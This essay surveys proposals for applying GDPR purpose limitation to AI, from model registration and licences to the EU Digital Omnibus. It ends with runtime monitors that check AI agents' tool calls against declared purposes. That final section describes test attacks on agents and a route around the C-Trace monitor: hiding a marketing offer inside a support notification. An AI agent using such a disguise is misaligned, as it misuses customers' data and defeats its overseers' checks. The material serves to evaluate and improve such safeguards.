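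Ruschemeier told heise online that datasets are much harder to regulate than models, which can't suddenly appear all over the world because they require a certain infrastructure. That is true of training the largest models but less true of copying them. Something like the voice model might run on an ordinary computer, so much would depend on the authority's decision before release. Ruschemeier also wants large technology companies to prove where their training data come from, much as backward accountability would require, but she was "not particularly hopeful" about it.

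Hosting has its own drawbacks. A hospital that hosts the voice model receives recordings of other clinics' patients, which puts more sensitive data in one place. For general-purpose models, the hosts would largely be the companies whose power worries Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier. Requiring hosted access would stop a model from spreading, but the developer would keep the model, the customer relationships and control over who gets access.

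### What happens to general-purpose models

The two rules are easiest to apply when somebody collected the training data for a recognisable reason. They are harder to apply to web text, which people publish for many different reasons. One person posted a recipe to share it, another asked a forum about a rash, and a council published its minutes because it had to. Read strictly, the first rule would let a developer train on each text only for its original purpose, and no general-purpose model could respect all of these purposes at once.

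A developer might reply that it collected the text itself by scraping, and that its purpose in doing so was to train a general-purpose model. The first rule would then exclude almost nothing. This reading fits badly with backward accountability, which is supposed to lead back to the *original* purpose. But the strict reading also has a problem, because a person who writes a blog post isn't collecting data for anything, so there may be no earlier purpose to find.

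In their German article, which takes account of the final AI Act, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that purpose limitation should cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, and they accept that this rules out models with no fixed purpose. Democratic processes, rather than the companies that build the models, would produce a list of permitted purposes, acceptable contexts and relevant actors. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier leave the detailed list to a separate work.

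Under such a scheme, an AI company could presumably still train a large language model and supply it to the retailer if customer support was on the list, but it could not sell the same model for unlisted uses. A chat assistant that responds to any request would be unlawful in its present form, unless the list contained an entry so broad that it hardly limited anything. This would be a far bigger change than the GDPR or the AI Act has made.

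Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier deny that democratic control over secondary uses is a radical idea. They cite the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing electronic health data, which lists permitted and prohibited purposes for reusing the data. In the proposal they analysed, the permitted purposes included monitoring public health, producing statistics, teaching, and developing algorithms that contribute to public health or social security. The prohibited purposes included advertising and using the data to exclude people from insurance or raise their premiums.

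The precedent suits the voice model, because it rules out exactly what the insurer wants to do, but it is less helpful for a language model. Health data come from one sector, legislators can describe their main uses in a page or two, and researchers have to apply for access. Even so, Ruschemeier described the permitted purposes to heise online as very broad, and thought it unclear how anyone would control the further use of anonymised data. A list of permitted purposes for language models would have to cover most office work, education, programming and private life.

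Under the more modest part of the proposal, exceptionally large models would normally have to register, so the database would probably include most leading general-purpose models. But registration would limit a model only if the authority insisted on a stated purpose that excludes some uses. If it accepted the kind of description that satisfies CNIL, the database would record what the model can do without ruling much out. This could still help authorities see which models exist and what risks their developers expected. For general-purpose models, though, any real limit would have to come from the list of permitted purposes or the authority's power to refuse an open release, and the purpose of the training data, the proposal's starting point, would play hardly any part.

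### Objections from the big data debate

Direct criticism of the proposal seems rare. Funta and Kohlenz cite the proposal when they discuss companies that repurpose trained models, and they agree that existing legal doctrine does not sufficiently resolve the problem, but their own solution stays within the GDPR. They treat training, validation and application as separate stages, each of which may involve a change of purpose, and read the compatibility test as allowing only limited flexibility. This approach gives the retailer's customers more protection, but it can't restrict the sale of an anonymous model.

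The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt raised an older objection in 2013, when she wrote about big data. Companies analyse large datasets hoping to find patterns that nobody predicted, so requiring them to name a use beforehand wrongly assumes that they can know what they will find. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that this supports their approach. Under it, researchers could explore data freely, with basic research as a valid purpose, and the limit would apply to the resulting model. Anyone who wanted to put that model to practical use would need a new review.

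The reply works for the voice model, because once the hospital has discovered that speech predicts depression, it knows what it has built and can say what the model is for. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not know everything the model can do even after training, and its customers keep finding new uses after release. Hildebrandt's objection therefore applies after training as well. A regulator could require a fresh review for every new use, but this would mean a great many reviews, and much of the commercial value of a general-purpose model comes from not needing them.

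### Licences as a private alternative

Owners of data and models can try to impose similar limits by licence, without a new law. Mühlhoff told heise online that even open data should carry licences that limit the purposes of its use. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) introduced an early template, the Montreal Data License, which lets a dataset's owner decide how others may use a model trained on it and the model's output. Under its research option, for example, the model and its output may be used only in connection with research, and the recipient may not make the model available to third parties.

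If the hospital shared its recordings on those terms, the insurer could not lawfully use the resulting model to assess applicants. Other options in the template would protect the callers less. The internal-use option lets a company use the output internally for any purpose, as long as it does not provide the output to third parties or commercialise the model. An insurer could argue that scoring its own applicants is internal use. Most of the options govern who may profit from a model or receive it, which is understandable in a commercial licence, but they do little to limit what the model is used for.

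A licence also depends on an owner who wants to enforce it. The hospital that wrote a research-only licence can later sell the insurer a different one, and the patients and callers, who are not parties to either, may have no say. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would bind the hospital and the insurer even if both wanted the sale. A licence also may not bind later recipients, because it is uncertain whether copyright protects a model's parameters. Without that protection, an owner may have no claim against somebody who obtained a copy without agreeing to the terms.

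The limited evidence on compliance is not encouraging. Most major AI companies attach acceptable use policies to their generative models, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). Some terms forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competitor. Developers have nevertheless produced many datasets and models this way, some of them openly. The makers of GPT4All, for example, trained the chatbot on output from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo.

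Those developers were ignoring a clause that protects a company from competition, and many of them may have thought it unfair. An insurer might take a ban on screening applicants for depression more seriously, because it answers to a regulator and has a reputation to lose. But GPT4All's makers disclosed what they had done, so OpenAI could see it. An insurer that put the voice model inside its scoring system would have good reason to keep quiet, and the hospital would have no obvious way of finding out.

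## Fourth view: purpose limitation should be relaxed for general-purpose AI

Hildebrandt argued that a company using big data can't name a use it has yet to discover. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier respond by moving the limit from the data to the finished model. Other scholars concluded that the law should stop fixing uses in advance and instead judge each use by its benefits and risks when it arises. These scholars were writing about companies that searched their records for patterns, but their argument is stronger for a model that developers sell on the promise that customers will find new uses for it.

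### Unforeseen uses and empty wording

The legal scholar Tal Zarsky set out the argument in *Incompatible* (2017), an article on the GDPR and big data. Big data analysts look for unsuspected correlations, often in data collected for another reason. Zarsky argued that if companies obeyed the GDPR, their analysis would become less efficient and Europeans would lose some of the benefits. Otherwise, the provisions that fitted big data badly, including purpose limitation, would soon become irrelevant in practice. He doubted that people would necessarily gain more privacy in either case.

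Both outcomes can be seen in AI. A retailer that collected support chats in 2017 to resolve delivery problems had no reason to mention training a language model, yet those chats may now be its best record of what customers ask. Developers who scrape the web have the opposite problem, because the wording that CNIL accepts for a language model covers nearly everything such a model can do. On this view, a rule that a company can satisfy with one well-drafted sentence mainly creates legal work. The Center for Data Innovation's proposal to spare developers of general-purpose models is a moderate version of this position.

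In *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (2016), Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, of Tilburg University in the Netherlands, proposed dropping purpose limitation as a separate requirement. The single test, at every stage from collection to deletion, would be whether the organisation has a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. A new use far from the original purpose could then go ahead if it did some good and little harm.

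This test would change the results for the retailer. A vendor that wants to train a general-purpose model on the retailer's support chats would probably fail the compatibility test, but it might pass a pure balancing test if it removed names and sensitive details and checked that the model did not repeat anybody's messages. Ranking job applicants, which purpose limitation hardly restricts, would face strict scrutiny under a risk-based test because somebody could miss out on a job. This is a good argument for the fourth view, because the existing rule is stricter about the training than the ranking, and most people would probably worry more about the ranking.

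The balancing test, however, also depends on what the data are for, because a regulator can't weigh an interest that a company has not specified. And nobody can foresee all the risks of a general-purpose model without foreseeing its uses. Supporters can answer that a company can repeat a risk assessment whenever a new use appears, whereas it has to fix a purpose at the start. This is a fair reply as long as somebody does repeat the assessment. But the company would normally decide when a use is new enough to need one, and it would be weighing its own profits against the interests of people who don't know about the assessment.

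### Biega and Finck on using less data

In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Asia Biega and the legal scholar Michèle Finck questioned the technical premise of this debate, arguing that data-driven systems could work with much less data than they use. They treated the two principles together because minimisation depends on the purpose. They also accepted that there were real obstacles to turning either principle into something an engineer could apply.

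Their experimental evidence came from recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. In a 2020 study with three colleagues, Biega and Finck took datasets of film ratings and reviews of places, withheld part of the users' histories, and measured how well standard recommendation algorithms still worked. They tried several ways of choosing which entries to keep, such as at random or by most recent. The average loss of quality was often small, but some users' recommendations suffered noticeably more. A company that reduced its data until average quality began to fall could therefore already be serving some customers badly.

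The result does not carry over directly to large language models. A film recommender has one task and an agreed measure of success, so its developer can remove data and see when the predictions get worse. A general-purpose model has thousands of tasks, and a passage useless for most of them may help with one. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers with a larger computing budget should increase the amount of training text in proportion to the size of the model. Their model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), outperformed a model four times its size trained on far less text.

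However, developers can need a lot of text without needing a lot of personal data. Moerel's IAPP opinion piece *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training* describes GPT-NL, a Dutch language model whose makers used no scraped data, only material from the government, libraries, archives and publishers that had opted in. They kept information about a person only if that person had a Wikipedia page and the information concerned their public role. GPT-NL suggests that developers can build a general language model with a much narrower set of personal data, though not that such a model can match the strongest ones.

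Biega and Finck's finding applies best to fine-tuning. A retailer that wants its assistant to explain refunds better can test whether 5,000 chats work as well as 500,000, because it knows what it is measuring. Even for fine-tuning, the finding supports data minimisation more directly than purpose limitation, because a film recommender that needs only a tenth of its users' ratings might still be good at guessing their politics.

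### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission adopted parts of the case for relaxation in November 2025, in the data part of the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have stated that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Moerel's IAPP article summarises the conditions as enhanced safeguards and an unconditional right to opt out. The other requirements for legitimate interest, including the balancing test, would still have applied.

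With a second amendment, the Commission wanted to settle the disagreement over the effect of the research presumption in Article 5(1)(b) by stating that controllers need not apply the compatibility test to scientific research at all. The amendment would affect purpose limitation more directly than Article 88c, because a developer whose training counted as research could reuse old data without showing any link to the purpose for which they were collected.

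The third change was an exemption for sensitive data, such as details of health or religion, that end up in a training set although the developer doesn't need them. The developer would have to try to keep such data out and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would instead have to prevent the model from revealing or using the data. The exemption would not apply where the purpose itself required the sensitive data. Moerel doubts that this works for language models. A model meant to answer questions about public figures needs data such as the Pope's religion, so its developer leaves them in deliberately. Whether sensitive data are necessary therefore depends on what the model is for, which the developer of a general-purpose model has trouble specifying.

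The two European data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, adopted a Joint Opinion on the proposal on 10 February 2026. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, they saw no need to add legitimate interest as a basis for training AI models. If legislators kept the provision, the bodies wanted clarity on the legitimate interest assessment and the right to object, and more transparency. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the same opinion as favourable, provided that there were safeguards. The two accounts are broadly consistent, because the EDPB had accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest could support AI training, so it could regard the new article as harmless in principle but unnecessary.

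Civil society groups were more worried about how companies would use the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, accepted that legitimate interest can be a suitable basis if the controller applies the three-step test correctly, but listed the special provision for AI among its concerns. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) criticised the drafting for using the ambiguous phrase "where appropriate", leaving the "operation" of AI undefined, omitting the interests of third parties, and allowing member states to bring back a consent requirement.

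The word "operation" is undefined, which matters for the offer on shoes. If the retailer's AI agent writes and sends the email, the retailer is arguably using the customer's address in the operation of an AI system. If an ordinary mailing program sends the same email, the special article doesn't apply. The customer's position would then depend on which software the retailer uses, which seems hard to justify.

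### How the Council dropped the AI article and brought it back

Several member states objected to a rule for one technology. The GDPR is meant to be technology-neutral, so that the same principles apply to a filing cabinet and a neural network. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia argued in March that Article 88c and two other proposed articles raised concerns about technology neutrality.

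In April the presidency of the Council, which chairs negotiations among the governments and was then held by Cyprus, proposed deleting Article 88c. It gave its reasons in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026):

- Data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest, so the article added no legal certainty.
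- A rule for AI alone would contradict the technology-neutral design of the GDPR.
- Singling out one legal basis might suggest that it ranked above the others, when controllers are supposed to choose the most appropriate basis case by case.
- An unconditional right to object might be hard to put into practice for technical reasons.

The April draft kept a narrower exemption for sensitive data, limited to "incidental and residual" processing. It also kept the research change and restored a reference to Article 6(4), so that research would need no additional compatibility test. The presidency also proposed a stricter definition of scientific research. Research would have to be autonomous and independent, contribute to the public interest, develop scientific knowledge, follow a systematic method and ethical standards, and be open to verification. A university group studying how models memorise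 text could probably meet these conditions, but a vendor's product team fine-tuning a model on refund queries probably could not. Under recital 29 of the February draft, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the vendor's own declaration that the work was research would not be enough.

Supporters of the Commission's proposal were disappointed. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a June commentary from Truth on the Market, criticized the draft for moving most of the reforms into recitals, which can guide interpretation but do not bind like articles, and into guidance from the EDPB, whose mandate the draft expanded. The governments were due to agree on a common position at the end of June. Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from AAVIT, an industry association that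 welcomed the delay.

Ireland took over the Council presidency in July and revived the AI article. *KI* (2026), by noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation led by the lawyer Max Schrems, reported the proposal from a leaked document. By 6 October the article looked likely to pass, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. On 21 October the Council adopted its negotiating position with the article restored as Article 88bis, six months after Agence Europe had reported that the option was definitively ruled out.

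Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the new text allows a company to process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). The balancing test remains because it is part of that basis. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to AI processing on any legal basis.

The reference to Article 21 appears to give people less than the Commission had offered, which was an unconditional right to object, with no grounds needed. Under Article 21, a person normally has to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it shows compelling reasons. Moerel thought the unconditional right made sense for a company's own users but not for web scraping, where it would require a worldwide register of everyone who had opted out. The register would not protect people who had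 never heard of it or who forgot to sign up, like the 80-year-old grandmother in Moerel's example.

### Whether Article 88bis removes the compatibility test

Having a legal basis and respecting purpose limitation are separate conditions. A retailer might have a legitimate interest in training a model, but only hold data collected for an incompatible purpose. The question is whether Article 88bis would require a company with ten years of old chats to meet both conditions or only the first.

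The better reading is that it would have to satisfy both. On Cornelißen's account, the article refers to legitimate interest but leaves Article 5(1)(b) and Article 6(4) in force. Recital 30 of the Council's February draft supports this reading. It allowed AI developers to rely on legitimate interest but left intact "all other requirements and principles" of the GDPR, which include purpose limitation. The article was later removed and then restored, so the draft is evidence of what the drafters intended but doesn't prove what the October text means.

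The research amendment also supports this reading. To exempt reuse for research from the compatibility test, the Commission proposed changing Article 5(1)(b) and mentioned the test, but it proposed nothing similar for AI development in general. The 2012 draft of the GDPR would have let a new legal basis justify an incompatible use, but legislators left that rule out of the final text, so a court would probably want clear words before concluding that they had now adopted it for AI.

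Article 6(4) exempts some uses that are based on EU or national law, and a company could argue that Article 88bis is an EU law authorising the new use. But the exemption covers laws for public objectives, and Article 88bis does not look much like one, because it lets each company rely on its own interest if that interest is not overridden.

If the test survives, the retailer's position changes little. It could rely on Article 88bis as its legal basis for fine-tuning its own assistant, but would still have to show a close enough link with the customers' original requests. The vendor would gain the same legal basis for its general-purpose model, but the weak link between that model and a customer's request about a late parcel would remain a problem.

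### How much would be left in practice

noyb reads the Council's position very differently. In noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, the organisation argued that companies could now do "basically anything" with personal data in the context of AI. It expected the law to assume automatically that a company's interest prevails, even over people who have never been its customers and for messages they wrote decades ago. It also regarded the safeguards as empty, since Article 21 and Article 24 (the general duty to put the GDPR into practice) apply to any processing already.

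noyb is right about the safeguards. Repeating a duty that already exists gives nobody new protection. Its claim about automatic lawfulness is harder to accept. If the article refers to Article 6(1)(f), it brings in the balancing test, and a company can still lose that test. Cornelißen describes the rule as not entirely new, because providers often rely on legitimate interest for training today, though lawyers dispute it. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also for netzpolitik.org, treats Article 6 as the continuing legal basis but calls it shaky. On this reading, Article 88bis confirms something that companies already do and makes it harder to challenge.

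Recent cases show that current law is already lenient. Moerel recounts that in 2019 the British and Hamburg regulators treated a service provider's reuse of its users' data as incompatible with the original purpose and required an opt-in. In May 2025 the Irish regulator listed the changes Meta had agreed to before training its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users. These included a clearer notice, an easier objection form, filters on the training data and the model's output, and a written compatibility assessment. Two days later a Cologne court refused to stop the training. In September 2025 the British regulator allowed LinkedIn to proceed with similar safeguards, while the Dutch regulator expressed serious concerns about the company's plans.

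These cases show that a large platform can pass the compatibility test with posts that people wrote before they had any idea of such training. They don't prove that regulators simply reversed themselves, because the data were not all of the same kind. Moerel concluded that for a company's own user data, the Commission's article matched developing practice and "seems unnecessary". Companies can therefore already do much of what noyb fears they will do with old data, if they offer an opt-out.

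Confirming that practice in legislation would still make it harder for a regulator to question whether an AI company's interest is legitimate at all. The compatibility test and the balancing test also consider similar facts, such as people's expectations, the consequences for them and the safeguards. A company that had passed one test would have most of its arguments ready for the other, and a regulator might be less inclined to insist on the difference between them. Article 88bis could therefore weaken purpose limitation without changing its text.

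The Council's rules on pseudonymised data may matter more. The Council kept the definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change. But Cornelißen reports that under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. If the retailer replaced names and order numbers with codes and sold the chats to a vendor that couldn't identify anyone, the GDPR would not apply to the vendor's training, and the vendor would need neither Article 88bis nor a compatible purpose. The retailer would still have to justify the sale, and the vendor would have to be sure that customers had not identified themselves in the text.

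### Germany's vote and the next steps

noyb reported that the Council approved the change with Germany's support. Rudl reported that Germany voted against the Council's position, together with Austria and Estonia. Rudl's account is probably the more reliable on the vote, because it names the countries that opposed the text and gives some of Germany's reasons. Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the package beforehand and disagreed with the Council about cookie banners. Cornelißen, who relies on netzpolitik.org for the vote, adds that Germany thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly.

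None of these objections was about training AI on old data, so Germany may have supported the AI article and voted against the package for other reasons. In that case, noyb's statement would be misleading about the vote but not about the article. Germany's opposition to the package is not evidence that its government wanted to preserve purpose limitation.

The Council's position is not law. The European Parliament has to agree its own position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission, a process called trilogue. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. The report largely preserved the GDPR safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*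 (2026).

Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and the related rules on electronic privacy. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) scored the amendments by whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, scored lowest, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had clearly positive scores and the liberal Renew group came out even. noyb is a campaign group and used its own standard, but its scores fit Ströbele Romero's report in October that the camps in Parliament were still far apart. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, also reports that Parliament's negotiations paused after a conflict inside the EPP. In October, Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Until the institutions agree on a text, the retailer and the vendor have to apply the GDPR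 as it stands, including the compatibility test.

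## Fifth view: purposes can be enforced in software on AI agents

A company can give a general-purpose model a narrow job without any change to the GDPR. The model behind the retailer's assistant can do thousands of things, but it can look up a customer or send an email only through tools the retailer connects to it. Engineers who hold the fifth view want software between the agent and those tools to check each action against a list of the retailer's declared purposes.

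This avoids the question of what the model as a whole is for, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier found so difficult. The same model can work for a retailer under one list and for a hospital under another. The check also doesn't depend on the system prompt. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that a system prompt can discourage a forbidden action but can't stop it.

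### Purpose labels in databases

Engineers first built such checks for databases and called the method purpose-based access control. Ordinary access control depends on who is asking, so a nurse may open a patient's file and a cleaner may not. Purpose-based access control also depends on what the request is for. *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (Wolf, Pallas and Tai, 2021) gives the example of health data that a system releases for treating the patient but not for drug research.

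Early systems used a flat list of purposes, and later ones arranged them in a hierarchy. "Marketing", for instance, might have "email offers" and "market research" beneath it. Each request states a single purpose, which the software compares with the allowed and prohibited purposes on the data. It grants the request if two conditions hold:

- the stated purpose, or one above it in the hierarchy, is in the allowed set;
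- neither the stated purpose nor any purpose above it is in the prohibited set.

A customer could therefore allow marketing in general but prohibit email offers. A request for market research would then succeed, while a request for a mailing list would fail.

Researchers have built versions of this method for several commercial and open-source databases. Wolf and colleagues extended it to data that move between programs without being stored, such as speed readings from a shared car. The sender attaches purposes to a stream of readings, and each receiving program subscribes with its own purpose. Software between them delivers the readings only if the purposes match.

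A system that trusts the stated purpose will give billing data to a marketing program that gives its purpose as "billing". Some systems take the purpose from the user's role instead, but a person in that role can still use the data for another purpose. The proposal for "Hippocratic databases", named after the doctors' oath, included comparing each request with earlier requests for the same stated purpose and flagging unusual ones. *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, by Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, ties an action's purpose to its workflow, the series of steps it belongs to.

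### When an action is "for" a purpose

Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), objected that all these methods assume somebody has already labelled the actions correctly using only intuition. They proposed that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible, a definition they had first set out in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011).

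In the paper's example, a hospital doctor takes an X-ray and sends it to the doctor's own private practice for a specialised test. The hospital lets staff share records only for treatment. An auditor wants to know whether the doctor was trying to help the patient or to earn a fee.

The auditor builds a model of the doctor's situation, known as a Markov decision process. It lists the states the doctor can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to a given new state. Each action also gets a score, r, for how well it serves the purpose under investigation. Somebody planning only for treatment would choose the actions with the highest expected value of

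r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later benefits count for less. Tschantz and colleagues also rule out redundant actions, which the planner could drop without losing any of the total.

Suppose the X-ray shows the problem immediately in 90% of cases. If the doctor sends it to the practice anyway in one of those cases, the diagnosis comes later and scores less. A doctor planning only for treatment wouldn't do that, so the auditor has found a violation. In the other 10% of cases, the doctor needs the outside test, so sending the X-ray is the best plan for treatment. But a doctor who cared only about the fee would also send it, and the log would be identical.

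A single action therefore reveals little about its purpose. Sending an X-ray may be right or wrong depending on what the X-ray showed, what else the doctor could have done, and what the doctor was trying to achieve. Tschantz and colleagues concluded that an auditor can sometimes prove a violation, but that proving compliance is practically impossible. An auditor can usually show, at best, that someone behaved as a person with the right purpose would have.

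They tested the definition in an online survey, using the answers of 187 people. In the survey's scenario, a hospital employee shares a patient's record with a specialist, under a rule that allows this only for treatment. When the employee planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% thought the employee had obeyed the rule. When the employee planned only to cut costs but the treatment worked, 71% thought the employee had broken it. Most people therefore judged by the plan rather than the result, though the questions mentioned plans explicitly, which may have encouraged them to.

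The definition takes a lot of work to apply, because somebody has to model the whole situation. Even with a small model of 16,250 states, each audit took between four and 70 minutes on a laptop. The method is designed mainly for audits after the event, whereas a check on an AI agent has to finish before the agent's next action. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, moved towards such checks by expressing purposes in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, with the aim of enforcing them at run time.

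### How C-Trace checks an agent

C-Trace, which Kahani and colleagues published in June 2026, applies this kind of checking to AI agents. It treats a conversation as a sequence of events, called a trace. An event can be a user's message, the assistant's reply, a tool call, a tool result, a consent or a request for erasure. As each event occurs, a monitor records which categories of personal data the event carries and which purposes it serves.

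The monitor gets the purposes mainly from a table that the company writes in advance. One of the four test cases is a shopping agent much like the retailer's assistant, with this table:

| Tool | Purpose | Personal data the purpose may use |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | Support | Email address, order number |
| Issue a refund | Support | Email address, order number |
| Notify a customer | Support | Email address, order number |
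| Place an order | Sales | Email address, order number |
| Send a marketing email | Marketing | Email address |

If the user's request names a further purpose, the monitor adds it to the event. It then applies four rules, based on consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure. The purpose-limitation rule is the simplest. For every event e in the trace, P(e), the set of purposes attached to e, must be a subset of D, the set of purposes the company has declared. An event therefore fails if even one of its purposes is undeclared. For example, if a user asks the shopping agent to export an address for analytics, the monitor adds "analytics" to the event's purposes and blocks the event because "analytics" is not in D.

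The other rules work in a similar way. An event that carries personal data needs earlier consent for the same purpose, unless the company has marked that purpose as a legitimate interest. A tool call may carry only the data that its purposes need. After a person asks for erasure, no event may disclose that person's identifier. The monitor blocks events that break a rule, though in some cases it can remove the unnecessary data and check the event again. It logs every event, including those it blocks.

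### The offer on shoes

Suppose the retailer's agent has resolved a late delivery and then tries to email the customer an offer on shoes. Under the table above, the email passes the purpose-limitation rule because the company has declared marketing as a purpose, but the consent rule blocks it unless the customer has opted in. A message from the customer saying "I already agreed to marketing" does not count as opting in, because C-Trace accepts consent only from the company's own system for recording it.

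If the retailer had declared only support, the purpose-limitation rule would block the email by itself. But the retailer could later add "marketing" to the list, and the email would then pass that rule even though the customer gave the address for a delivery. The GDPR compares a new use with the purpose for which the controller collected the data, whereas C-Trace compares it with the current list. Purpose-based access control in databases is closer to the GDPR because it attaches the purpose label to the data rather than to the deployment.

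C-Trace also has no compatibility test, so it would block an undeclared use even if the link to the original purpose was close enough to satisfy a court. Kahani and colleagues describe their rules as one reasonable reading of the GDPR and let companies replace them, so a lawyer could assess a use first and then add it to the list.

A more serious problem is that the agent could put the offer at the bottom of a message about the late parcel and send it with the tool for notifying customers instead of the marketing tool. The table classes the notification tool as support, which needs no consent because the company has marked it as a legitimate interest. The message uses only an email address and an order number. Unless the user's request had named marketing, all four rules would allow the message, and the customer would receive the same offer.

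### What the tests measured

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: the shopping agent, an airline's customer service agent, a medical records agent and a bank's agent for signing up customers. They adapted the first three from published examples and wrote the fourth themselves. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The researchers set it up not to refuse requests, so that the results would reflect the monitor alone. For each agent, they ran 400 conversations designed to cause one of the four kinds of violation, and 100 legitimate ones, half of which looked suspicious. A separate program decided whether a violation had got past the monitor.

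Without a monitor, attempts to make the agents use data for an undeclared purpose succeeded in 8% to 100% of conversations, depending on the agent and the type of test. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognises personal data, made little difference in the harder set of tests because it has no information about which purposes a company has declared. With C-Trace and perfect recognition of data categories, no violation of any kind succeeded, and C-Trace blocked nothing legitimate. It typically added about two millionths of a second per event.

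Real software misreads data, so they also tested the monitor with added errors. When it missed each data category with a probability of 10%, at most 12% of the violations that would otherwise have occurred got through. When it instead detected categories that weren't there, also with a probability of 10%, it wrongly flagged at most 16% of legitimate traffic. At an error rate of 50%, these maximums rose to 60% and 54%.

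This noise didn't affect the purpose-limitation rule, because the errors were in the data categories and the rule checks only the purpose label. Violations aimed at the rule succeeded 0% of the time, even at the highest error rate. The tests therefore show that the monitor correctly compares labels with a list, but not how often the labels would be right in a real company.

The rule also blocked fewer undeclared uses than its name suggests. When Kahani and colleagues switched it off, undeclared uses succeeded in only 0%, 1%, 9% and 19% of attempts on the four agents, because the consent rule already blocked most of them. The consent rule would offer less protection for an agent whose main purposes rest on legitimate interest, so the accuracy of that agent's purpose labels would matter more.

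### Permissions taken from the user's request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, also from June 2026, bases an agent's permissions on the user's latest request. A server turns the request into a short-lived certificate that lists the kinds of action the request justifies, the records it covers and the limits on any change. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate allows reading and summarising but not exporting. The server hides the export tool from the agent and rejects any attempt to call it.

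The certificate can only narrow what the company already permits. It draws on the user's message and ignores instructions in attachments, web pages or earlier tool results, so a document that tells the agent to export everything can't add that permission. The server also checks the content of a call, so if the user asks for an entry of 23.50, a correct certificate blocks an entry of 2,350.

This would deal well with the offer on shoes. A customer who asks where a parcel is has given no reason to send a marketing email, so the agent would never see the marketing tool, even if the retailer had declared marketing as a purpose. The certificate can also expire when the agent finishes the task, which would stop it from contacting the customer again a week later.

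The method depends on accurate certificates, which the language models in the tests were poor at writing. Three open-weight models identified the broad kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. In 198 trials with a hostile or ambiguous request, the whole system carried out no unsafe action but accepted 40 unsafe drafts, which a person would still have had to approve. Most of these drafts went beyond what the user had asked for, in cases where the certificate had set no firm limit.

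The system was also barely usable. Of 108 trials with a legitimate request, it completed none without human review. It produced a draft for review in 36, and in 67 the model made a malformed call. In a reanalysis of the same trials, stricter handling of the certificates removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. The tasks were all synthetic. The models were well behind the best available, and stronger ones would presumably make fewer malformed calls.

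A better model would not solve the hiring case, though. When the retailer's manager pastes in CVs and asks for a ranking, the request justifies the ranking. The company's existing permissions might stop the agent from opening a personnel database, but it needs no tool to rank text already in the conversation. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) makes the related point that customer service agents serve many people with different goals, so no single user's wishes should determine what the agents may do.

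### A profile of what the agent is for

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper from November (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), therefore takes an agent's purpose from three sources instead of relying on the user's request. In order of priority, these are the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. A lower source can add detail but can't authorise something that a higher one prohibits. A language model turns these sources into a profile of the agent's mission, permitted tasks, tools, data and boundaries.

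Another language model then compares each request with the profile and classifies it as benign, out of scope, abusive (a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent) or malicious (an attack on its security). The manager's request would probably count as out of scope, since it is outside a customer service agent's job but isn't hostile. C-Trace could miss it. Ranking involves no tool call for the table to classify, so the monitor would have to recognise from the manager's message that the purpose is recruitment.

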